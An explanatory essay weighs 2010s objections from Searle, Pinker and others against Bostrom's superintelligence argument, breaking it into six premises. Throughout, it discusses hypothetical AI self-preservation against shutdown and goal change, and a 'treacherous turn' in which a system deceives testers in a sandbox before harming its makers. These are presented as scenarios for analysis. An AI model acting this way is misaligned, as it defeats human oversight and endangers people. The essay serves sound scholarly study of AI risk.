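# Objections to Bostrom's case for AI existential risk in the 2010s, and how well they answer it

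## Bostrom's argument and what it takes to answer it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014, when he was director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His best-known claim is that building one could, by default, end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that the book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It was already a New York Times science bestseller when Bostrom took questions from Reddit users later that year in *Science AMA Series*.

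Parts of the argument predate the book. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out two theses about intelligence and goals on which the book relies. John Danaher, a legal philosopher whose series of blog posts on the book began with *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), saw little difference between the paper's defence of the thesis about final goals and the book's. A few months before the book, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, presented a seven-page version of the argument for general readers and answered three common objections. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley that worked on the same problem.

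The book also appeared during a period of public alarm about AI. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists asked in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* whether people were taking AI seriously enough. In August the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He later told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. In December Hawking said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". By the middle of 2015 Musk had given $10 million for safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre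 under Bostrom, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book.

John Searle, a philosopher of mind at Berkeley, objected that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, so they have nothing that could turn them against anyone. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, holds that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He says evolution gave some animals that wish, but engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist, holds that a machine able to create explanations would be a person, and that humans could in principle understand anything it could.

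The warnings about AI in the press made different claims from Bostrom's book, so someone could refute them without refuting his argument. Hawking told the BBC that an AI "would take off on its own", whereas Bostrom treats a fast take-off as a serious possibility and says that nobody can rule out a slow one. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, which suggests malice, but Bostrom's machine need not be malicious.

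### The six premises

Readers have divided Bostrom's argument in different ways, since he does not number his premises. The philosopher Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped it as three main premises supporting the conclusion. Dividing it into six premises is more useful for sorting objections, because two of the claims critics attack most often are Bostrom's replies to the suggestions that engineers could simply program the machine carefully or test it first.

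| Premise | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build a superintelligence. | Possibility |
| Advantage | The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. | Possibility |
| Orthogonality | More or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. | Possibility |
| Convergence | Agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. | Likelihood |
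| Misspecification | A goal that stays safe when a machine pursues it without limit is hard to state and hard to instil. | Likelihood |
| Late detection | Good behaviour in tests does not prove good goals. | Possibility |

The least ambitious of these premises is that superintelligence is possible. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe human intelligence as an evolutionary accident, far below the limit that physics allows. Bostrom considers several ways to exceed it: artificial intelligence, emulating a human brain in software, genetic enhancement, links between brains and machines, and large networks of people and computers. Brundage reports that Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible route and expects it to surpass the others eventually, because people can copy software, edit it and give it more memory. Only one route has to succeed, so a critic who denies this premise has to explain why every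 route would fail.

Whether one machine can pull ahead of the others depends on how suddenly AI improves. Muehlhauser and Bostrom offer two mechanisms for a sudden change. If the right algorithms arrive late, there may already be enough cheap computing power to run many copies at high speed. And once a machine is as good as its makers at designing AI, it can improve itself, and each improvement can make it better at the next. Bostrom also gives a rough formula for the pace of improvement, effort divided by difficulty. None of this establishes that one machine will pull ahead, and Bostrom's book separately discusses worlds in which several powerful systems coexist. But his argument for catastrophe relies mainly on one machine taking the lead.

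Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends heavily on his definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis is that intelligence in this sense and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A machine could plan superbly and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

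Danaher thinks the major philosophical objection is that certain true beliefs, such as moral ones, might motivate anyone who holds them. A machine that learned enough about the world would then learn what is right and act on it. Bostrom could answer with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate, but he gives three replies that don't rely on it. A strong enough standing desire could override the pull of a moral belief, a machine might be excellent at planning without ever acquiring the beliefs in question, and engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to reject the first reply, since on that view moral beliefs are the ones most likely to prevail. He finds the second reply, about planning, harder to defeat. He concludes that the question is uncertain and recommends that people proceed as if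 Bostrom's orthogonality thesis were true.

The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it sounds. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The thesis therefore removes one reason to expect a good goal without giving any reason to expect a bad one.

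The next step in the argument, Convergence, concerns what machines would probably do. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: preserving oneself, keeping one's present final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still running then, so it has a reason to keep running even if its makers gave it no fear of death or interest in its own survival. Similarly, a machine whose final goal changes tomorrow will stop working towards the goal it has today, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

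Bostrom qualifies this thesis much more than his critics or admirers tend to. He notes that an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and that one with access to reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Agents that can't easily gather resources, or that have rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition applies to a singleton, his term for an agent with no significant rivals. The dangerous version of Convergence therefore depends on Advantage, and a good objection to Advantage would weaken both.

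Bostrom uses misspecification to answer the obvious suggestion that the people who build the machine should give it a harmless goal. Danaher, in a later post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), calls this suggestion the careful programming objection. Bostrom replies with examples of perverse instantiation, in which a machine satisfies its stated goal in a way that defeats its builders' intentions. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If it is told to do so without interfering with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres.

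Bostrom says explicitly that the machine in these stories may understand what its programmers meant. But its final goal is the one they wrote down, and knowing what they meant is useful to it only as a means to that goal. In an interview with Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, he separated two senses of empathy, reading other people's feelings and caring about them, and gave psychopaths as an example of people who have the first without the second. He expects an advanced AI to be good at reading minds, but thinks that making it care about people would take special design.

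Bostrom describes a related failure, infrastructure profusion, in which a machine covers everything within reach with equipment for achieving a modest-looking goal. A system that maximises its own reward signal might seize the signal and then use all available resources to keep it high. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* points out that such failures can happen only after builders have succeeded in making an extraordinarily competent agent, and that they leave no chance to try again.

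The examples are decent evidence that specifying a safe goal is hard, since several short, natural-sounding goals go wrong and the first few patches do not help. They are much weaker evidence about goals that engineers might give an AI by some method other than writing down a sentence. Bostrom grants that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of the number of possibilities Bostrom was entertaining.

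*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (Bostrom 2014), an extract from the book, illustrates Late detection with a story about driverless vehicles and military robots. At first they have accidents. Accidents become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter, so everyone concludes, with plenty of data, that smarter AI is safer. A group of researchers then builds a more general system and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The system behaves better as its intelligence rises, so the researchers let it out, and it destroys them.

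Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when a system behaves well while it is weak and harmfully once it is strong. In the simplest case, the system is deceptive from the start. A machine with bad goals has the same reason to cooperate during testing as one with good goals, because cooperation gets it released. But the turn can also happen without any deception at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the only way it can do this is to be helpful, earn money and answer questions pleasantly. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal has not changed, but the researchers could not have predicted from its years of honest good behaviour what it would do with more options.

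Bostrom's claim is about what could happen, and Danaher noticed a drawback to it. If safe and dangerous machines behave alike in every test, no amount of good behaviour can settle which kind one has. Bostrom's reasoning therefore protects his argument from a kind of evidence that would ordinarily count against it.

### From the premises to the conclusion

In the eighth chapter of the book, Bostrom considers whether the default outcome is doom. His argument runs roughly as follows. Someone may build a superintelligence, and perhaps nobody could stop the first one. Its intelligence doesn't guarantee a benign final goal, and its makers will have trouble giving it one. Most other goals would give it reason to keep acquiring resources indefinitely and to remove anything that might interfere. Humans might well interfere, and they are made of usable matter and need much more of it to live. Testing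 would not reliably reveal any of this beforehand. The first superintelligence could therefore cause human extinction while pursuing some other goal.

Even sympathetic readers differ on how strong the conclusion is. Betz calls it "a plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in machine intelligence driven by machines improving machines), and treats the explosion itself as no more than a serious possibility. Brundage reads Bostrom as arguing that the default is *likely* to be catastrophic. Which reading is right depends mostly on the Misspecification premise. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, a 2014 interview about the book, Bostrom said that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that a destructive goal is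 likely, because engineers do not pick goals at random from all possible goals. To show that, Bostrom needs a claim he makes at the end of the 2012 paper, that a superintelligence devoted to the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. If that is false, and good goals turn out to be easy to instil, the remaining premises describe a danger that competent builders could avoid.

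Muehlhauser's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) explained why capable systems would seek resources and why human values are hard to define precisely. He conceded that these points do not by themselves establish a serious existential threat, and that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of research.

### The paperclip example

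Bostrom's most famous illustration is a superintelligence that maximises the number of paperclips. According to Chen, Bostrom devised it to expose the mistake of picturing such machines as very clever mathematicians with human habits of mind. Critics often treat the example as the whole argument, so it helps to trace it through all six premises.

Imagine that a company puts an AI in charge of its factory, with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Engineers improve the system, and later it improves itself, until it outperforms people at nearly everything (Possibility). It does so well ahead of any rival, and soon no government can stop it (Advantage). It learns that people consider paperclips trivial, but this gives it no reason to make fewer (Orthogonality). Switching it off would reduce the number of paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent that, possibly by killing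 the people who might do it. Their bodies also contain atoms it could use (Convergence). The owners wanted paperclips they could sell, but the goal they wrote down had no such limit (Misspecification). During trials the system filled its orders and followed instructions, which it had reason to do while its owners could still shut it down (Late detection).

The paperclip example illustrates Orthogonality and Convergence well. It illustrates Misspecification poorly, and the smiling faces are a better example, because hardly anyone would give a powerful machine the goal of making paperclips. Readers who know only that example can reasonably wonder why the machine's owners were so foolish.

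### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom does not claim that superintelligence is near. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell quote his book's statement that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is close, or that anyone can date one precisely. They were responding to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had treated a poll on when superintelligence would arrive as a refutation of the book. Bostrom does report surveys of expert opinion on dates, but none of the six premises depends on them, and Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted to start safety work early because it might take decades. Brundage found the same misreading in newspaper pieces that listed the weaknesses of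 current AI as if they settled the matter.

The argument also does not require a conscious machine. Before the book appeared, Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote that a lack of consciousness would not stop machines from becoming far better than humans at steering the future towards their goals. Asked on Reddit whether AI needs consciousness, Bostrom said he did not understand the computational requirements well enough to have a strong view.

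Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice either. Most of the dangerous goals are not "evil in themselves", as he put it, and Muehlhauser described human extinction as a side effect of a machine using all available resources for some other purpose. Bostrom does not oppose the technology, and he told Reddit users that it would be bad news to discover that superintelligence was physically impossible.

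### When an objection engages

A critic engages with the argument, as opposed to its reputation, by passing four tests.

1. The critic states a claim that Bostrom makes, in something like the strength he gives it.
2. The criticism bears on one of the six premises, or on the step from them to the conclusion.
3. If the criticism is correct, the conclusion becomes weaker.
4. The critic deals with the reply to that criticism, if one was already in print.

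The last test is fair only for replies that a critic could have read. By the middle of 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom had answered people who proposed confining a dangerous AI, people who expected greater intelligence to bring better morals, and people who thought it was too early to work on the problem.

We can try the tests on an invented objection: "No factory owner has a use for unlimited paperclips. The owner would order a million, and the machine would make a million and stop." The critic has understood the example, including the role of the unlimited goal. The objection bears on Misspecification because it proposes a simple goal that looks safe. It would also matter a great deal, because if a finite target reliably made a machine stop, engineers could avoid much of the danger by never building maximisers.

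It fails the fourth test. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom had considered a machine told to make just 32 paperclips, and in the book he discussed a target of a million. A machine that reasons about probabilities will never be completely certain that it has reached its target. It can always count again, inspect the paperclips for defects, or make spares in case some are faulty, and more resources would help with all of these. The gain from each further check is tiny, but it is enough reason to keep checking if doing so has no downside under the machine's goal.

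The critic can still respond. Bostrom's footnote is about an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it always picks the action with the best average result by the measure of its goal. He also assumes that the extra checking has no relevant downside. A critic who argued that engineers need not build such agents, or could penalise them for idle effort, would have answered the published reply and passed all four tests. Passing the tests would not show that the improved objection is correct.

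An objection can fail these tests without being false. A columnist who wrote in 2014 that existing AI was brittle and narrow was right, but this did not contradict Bostrom, who said much the same in the interview about his book. The claim that high intelligence always brings moral goodness does contradict Orthogonality, but it is probably false, since, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom observe, it is easy to find people who are intelligent and immoral. The tests also leave out critics' motives, because people can doubt a danger for bad reasons and still be right. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) does classify the doubters and look for the root causes of their doubt, which may be a sensible way to study a controversy.

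## Searle on machines without consciousness

John Searle set out his objection in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. He had argued since 1980 that a computer does not get a mind by running a program, and in the review he used that argument to dismiss the fear of superintelligent computers. Searle died in September 2025, according to Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025).

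1. Some features of the world exist whatever anyone thinks about them, and others exist only because people treat things in a certain way.
2. A machine's computation exists only because people interpret what the machine does. Apart from their interpretation, there are only electrical changes.
3. Real beliefs, desires and motives require consciousness, and running a program does not make a machine conscious.
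4. A computer therefore has no beliefs, desires or motives of its own.
5. A malicious superintelligence is something to fear only if its malice is real.
6. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will set out by themselves to destroy us.

Searle distinguishes observer-independent things, such as mountains and molecules, which would be there even if nobody had any attitude towards them, from observer-relative things, such as money and marriage. Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar, uses these examples to explain the distinction in The Hedgehog Review (2014). A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and a chemist could not discover this by analysing the paper. For Searle, such facts are still not matters of taste, and anyone who denies that a ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars is wrong.

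Searle holds that machine computation, like money, depends on observers. When a person adds two and two, the addition happens in that person's mind. When a pocket calculator does it, the changes in its circuits are as real as a mountain, but they count as addition only because someone interprets them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post that quotes this passage at length, calls his point a semantic quibble. One could also object that not every interpretation fits every circuit. According to the philosopher Preston, Searle allows that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the more far-fetched interpretations, but insists that a symbol is a symbol only for someone who uses it as one.

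The claim that a program cannot produce a mind comes from the Chinese room, a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker might have written. In the version he wrote for Scientific American, the rule book is the program and he is the computer. He understands no Chinese, so he concludes that following a program is not enough to understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that a program may make a computer seem to understand a language without giving it real understanding.

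Philosophers have disputed this for decades, and some of Bostrom's other critics would reject it too. Pinker accepts the computational theory of mind, on which thinking is a kind of computation, and Deutsch believes that a creative AI would have a morality even if it were unconscious. But even if Searle is right about the Chinese room, his argument gives no reason to expect that machines without understanding would be too incompetent to be dangerous. The thought experiment assumes a system that can do everything a Chinese speaker could do in writing, without understanding any of it.

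Searle also leaves open that something other than a brain could think. He says that a computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart does, without muscle tissue. An artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce whatever in real brains causes consciousness, and Searle says that nobody yet knows how much of the biochemistry this would take. His conclusion therefore applies to computers that run programs, but not to several of Bostrom's routes to superintelligence. A genetically enhanced human would have real motives by Searle's standard, and so would a successful artificial brain.

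Searle's comparison with hearts also helps his argument less than it seems to. Unlike a simulated heart, which pumps no blood, a simulated planner still produces plans that a robot or a willing employee can carry out.

### Does a motive have to be real to be dangerous?

Searle anticipates the reply that only behaviour matters. He agrees that this is true for many purposes, since nobody needs an autopilot to be conscious. But if people are worried about a *maliciously motivated* superintelligence, he says, the malice has to be real, and without consciousness "there is no possibility of its being real". He grants that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognise, but he finds it unrealistic that computers would set out to do this from their own beliefs and desires. Peter Levine, a professor at Tufts University, makes the same point in *John Searle explains why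 computers will not become our overlords*, writing that the best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than the best tables and chairs.

Searle discusses machines with murderous instructions and machines with murderous wishes, but he leaves out the case Bostrom describes, the paperclip maximiser, which has neither.

None of the six premises mentions malice or consciousness, but several mention goals. Searle could try to argue that a computer cannot have goals, which would be more promising than arguing that it cannot have malice.

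Bostrom had already addressed consciousness in the book Searle was reviewing. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from Muehlhauser's institute, quotes two passages. In one, Bostrom says his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. The other is a footnote about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", the capacity for thoughts that are really about something. Bostrom writes that "pace Searle, it could", but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentions neither passage, although the footnote names him. He might have argued that Bostrom was wrong to call the question irrelevant, which would have been worth reading, but his objection does not address Bostrom's published answer.

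Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered the review within weeks. Searle had written that what matters are "the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. This is a little unfair, since Searle's sentence is about how to build an artificial brain, where it makes sense. But Hibbard's examples count against Searle's conclusion about danger. A self-driving car can kill someone without wishing to. A more capable machine might delude itself about what it observes, or modify the people whose approval it was built to win. Hibbard also expects humans competing with one another to be careless about such machines. He doesn't argue for any of this at length, but Searle's inference fails if even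 one serious danger does not depend on malice.

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, addressed the objection four years before Searle's review. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that human-level AI would probably lead to AI far beyond that level. He expected Searle and the philosopher Ned Block to object that even an exact emulation of a human brain might have no mind. He disagreed, believing that copying the brain's internal computational structure would also copy the mind. But he avoided the dispute by stipulating that "intelligence" would be measured wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

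A stipulation cannot show that anyone will build such systems, but it does require critics to explain why a machine without consciousness could not produce the outputs. Searle would struggle to do so, because his Chinese room argument assumes that such a machine could produce them. The mathematician Olle Häggström also reports in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* that Searle has admitted that a program running on a chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

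Someone else could make a serious objection to Bostrom's book that Searle did not. MIRI concedes that an AI might need human-like consciousness to match people at planning or at modelling other minds, since nobody knows what consciousness is for. If it did, and if computers could never be conscious, then no computer could be superintelligent. That would rule out the most plausible route to superintelligence and so weaken Bostrom's Possibility premise.

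### A chess program

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle denies that it literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. To play, he argues, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing, and of many other things, such as that a knight was threatening his queen.

Even if Searle is right that Deep Blue had no desire to win, it still beat Kasparov, and knowing that it lacked desires would not have helped him defend his pieces. MIRI imagines someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that crushes whatever it captures. That person would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about, and how good it is at doing so, before asking whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

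Häggström's version also addresses the idea that a machine does nothing on its own. Many chess programs judge positions with a formula whose numbers they adjust by playing huge numbers of games against themselves. A program might develop a strong tendency this way to put both its rooks on the c-file, one of the board's columns, although no programmer told it to. To avoid arguing over words, Häggström calls this tendency a "z-desire", with the z standing for zombie. The program has only a z-desire to double its rooks and makes only a z-decision to do so, but the rooks still end up on the c-file. He then asks why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same unsupervised way.

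The chess example refutes Searle's step from "no real desires" to "no danger of its own making", but it is much weaker as evidence that Bostrom is right. A chess program discovers unforeseen means only among the legal moves of chess, and Deep Blue never did anything to stop IBM from switching it off. To show that a machine could endanger people, Bostrom needs one that plans about the world outside the game, and he needs Convergence to be true of it.

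Software has done harm that nobody wanted. MIRI mentions Knight Capital, a firm that lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because its trading algorithms contained defective code. Like Deep Blue, the algorithms had no malice. But they did nothing to prevent the firm from stopping them, and the firm bore the loss.

### Are predictions about a machine's goals warranted?

Searle's other writings suggest a better objection than the one in his review. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consciousness and Language*, a discussion of his collected essays, Searle holds that a causal explanation must cite real features of the world. Information in an unconscious system is not such a feature, because it depends on an observer, who can find information processing in a system of any complexity. White quotes a related claim, that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the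 physical medium that runs it.

Bostrom uses Convergence to predict that the paperclip maximiser's goal would lead it to resist being switched off. But if the goal is only an observer's description, it cannot cause the machine to do anything. Worse, several descriptions may fit everything the machine has done so far but imply different future behaviour.

We can say that Deep Blue wanted to win, or that it chose whichever legal move its search scored highest. Both descriptions fit its match against Kasparov, but the first would mislead anyone predicting what it would do away from the board. A person who wanted badly enough to win might have drugged Kasparov's coffee, while Deep Blue would never have done so, however much more computing power IBM had given it. Bostrom makes predictions about machines in circumstances where nobody has observed one, so he risks making the same mistake.

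In this form, the objection is to a premise, and it would weaken the conclusion if it succeeded. But part of it can be answered quickly. Searle agrees that the electrical changes in a computer are observer-independent, and those changes move a robot's arm. If a machine's circuits are arranged so that it gets round successive obstacles and more paperclips result, that arrangement is a real feature of the world, whatever we call it. MIRI says that Bostrom could drop words like "belief" and "goal". The convergence thesis would then be that a machine which reliably brings about some outcome in many circumstances will usually also keep itself running when the outcome depends on it.

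*What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014), by an anonymous software engineer, offers another answer using Searle's own examples. A company exists only because people recognise it, but it has objectives and affects the world. If machines took over its jobs one at a time, they could keep pursuing those objectives even though none of them wanted anything. This answer is less convincing, because Searle can reply that companies act through the conscious people who recognise them. But it is a useful reminder that observer-relative things can still do harm.

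The philosopher Daniel Dennett has the most developed reply to the worry about prediction. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can work out what its voltages will do (the physical stance), assume that it works as designed and consult the program (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his instructions for the intentional stance, which are to work out what the agent ought to believe and then what it ought to desire, given its place in the world and its purpose, and to predict that it will act to satisfy those desires. A grandmaster facing a strong program cannot trace its code during the game, but can safely assume that it will not leave its queen where a pawn can take it.

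For Dennett, whether the program "really" has beliefs is beside the point. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a set of course notes, explains that anything counts as an intentional system if treating it as one lets us predict it, and that good chess computers pass. In *True Believers*, Dennett compares two views of belief. On one, having a belief is a plain internal fact, like being infected with a virus. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends on what the person asking is interested in. Dennett draws on both, holding that only an observer who treats something as an intentional system will see its beliefs, but that whether this strategy works is an objective matter. So he accepts much of what Searle says about observers but denies that they can attribute whatever they like, since someone who assumes that a chess program wants to lose will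 predict its moves badly.

This doesn't solve the problem of Deep Blue and the coffee. Dennett's strategy works for Deep Blue's chess moves, but that doesn't justify using it to predict anything else. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to tell when it is useful to say that something has wants. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical mechanism covers them all, so we learn something from "it wants food" that we wouldn't learn from the chemistry. A thermostat arguably fails this test, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does. By the same test, we should put more trust in predictions about what a machine "wants" as it reaches the same outcome in more varied ways.

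The superintelligence in Bostrom's argument would pass easily, because he supposes that it can pursue its goal in almost any domain. But Dennett himself doubted that engineers would build such a machine. In a 2019 debate with Chalmers, which Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he said that people should stop treating AIs as agents when they are not, and that we should want intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues. Chalmers replied that companies and armies would have strong incentives to let AI systems act on their own advice. His example was Tesla, whose cars at first only showed the driver a route and later gained a button that let them follow it on motorways. If Chalmers is right about the incentives, the best version of Searle's objection will get weaker as machines become more autonomous. Even so, we can't assume that a system pursues a goal everywhere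 just because it does so where people have observed it.

### How Searle read the two books

Floridi, the other author under review, wrote to The New York Review of Books that Searle's review was "astonishingly shallow and misguided". His main complaints were that Searle had wrongly attributed to him the view that the world in itself consists of information and a belief in "unrealistic artificial intelligence". His book was about ordinary devices that outperform people at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster", and he said outright that digital systems cannot think or know.

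Searle replied at length to the complaint about information but did not answer the one about AI. He quoted Floridi's statement that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real", and asked whether Floridi now wished to deny it. The question is fair, although in the fuller passage Searle quotes, Floridi says this follows *if* we interpret reality informationally. Searle also disputed Floridi's claim to have taken his central idea from Alan Turing.

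In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), Floridi repeated that Searle had wrongly portrayed him as a believer in true AI. Floridi was hardly neutral, since Searle had given his work a bad review. But he had no reason to defend Bostrom, because he agreed with much of Searle's view of computers and called any concern about superintelligence "laughable".

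Searle's summary of Bostrom has a similar fault. He wrote that Bostrom warns of an "impending apocalypse" and says intelligent computers will come "soon". MIRI points out that Bostrom made no such prediction about dates. So Searle credited both authors with bolder beliefs about machines than they held. But the philosopher McGinn (2014) praised the review in a letter as a model of philosophy for the public, and singled out the distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative information. He didn't mention Bostrom or danger.

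### Moral status

The argument would matter much more to how people ought to treat machines. If a computer has no experiences, nothing that happens to it can be good or bad for it. Engineers could delete it, confine it for years or rewrite its goals without wronging anyone. MIRI makes the same distinction with an example about bears. Hikers do not need to know whether bears are conscious to avoid them, but whether they are affects how hikers ought to treat them. Learning that an AI was conscious would likewise oblige people to consider its welfare, but would not necessarily change what they should expect it to do.

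Searle's view would also make Bostrom's catastrophe worse. In the 2019 debate Chalmers asked whether advanced AI would bring enhanced experience or "a mindless world without consciousness at all". If machines replaced humanity, some people might find consolation in the machines enjoying their existence, but on Searle's view the machines would not be conscious and so could not enjoy anything.

Searle's case against machine consciousness needs more than the Chinese room, which concerns understanding. In the review, he also compares a laptop's spell-checker with human thought and concludes that no computational system has psychological states. A commenter in Forumite's thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) objects to this argument, and the shortcomings of a spell-checker can't show that every possible program lacks such states. Since Searle allows that an artificial brain made of some other material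 might be conscious, even people who accept his whole argument would have to look at how a machine works before deciding that they have no obligations to it.

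## Pinker on intelligence and the wish to dominate

Unlike Searle, Steven Pinker explains thought as computation and motivation as feedback, so on his view a machine could really have goals and could in principle outdo the human mind. But he doubts that such a machine would want power.

Pinker made this objection in November 2014 on Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes short pieces by scientists. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) had compared belief in all-powerful computers to a religion, and Brockman invited responses, mentioning Bostrom's book in his introduction. Pinker (2015) repeated the argument almost word for word in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*.

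Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". A system can therefore be extremely clever without wanting anything in particular. He argues that people miss this because the cleverest creatures they know are human, and some humans want to rule others. He attributes that wish to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate" but did not shape computers. In his view, anyone who expects clever robots to depose their masters is projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. He finds it telling that prophets of AI rarely imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

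Pinker also expected slow progress and sensible safeguards, but his argument about motives depends on neither, and he has hardly changed it since. In *We're told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science, he blamed the fear partly on "a Nietzschean will to power".

### Where Pinker and Bostrom agree

Pinker's claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He later said so in a conversation with Stuart Russell published by the Future of Life Institute, where he called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. So he accepts one of Bostrom's premises but rejects the conclusion.

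Pinker can consistently accept Orthogonality and reject Bostrom's conclusion, since Orthogonality is only one of the argument's six premises. But he is wrong to use it as an objection to Bostrom. If intelligence doesn't bring any particular goals, it doesn't bring concern for people any more than it brings a wish to dominate. Pinker's peaceable problem-solver would still have some goal, and we need to know what it would do to achieve it.

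In his 2015 essay, Pinker asks whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards. He writes, "Why would it want to?" and moves straight on to alpha-male psychology, without considering Bostrom's answer. Bostrom argues that a machine might disable a safeguard because the safeguard prevents it from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. He calls this instrumental convergence.

Luke Muehlhauser gave that answer within weeks of the Edge discussion, in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He was glad that Pinker accepted Orthogonality, and he agreed that expecting machines to behave like megalomaniacal despots would be anthropomorphic. His example was an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would do best by turning all available resources into computers and removing anyone who might interfere, such as humans, who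 can build bombs and rival AIs. Muehlhauser suspected that Pinker and the other participants had not had time to read Bostrom's book.

His reply overstates the case. He called world takeover "a really good idea" for a machine with almost any goal and left out Bostrom's qualifications about rivals and resources.

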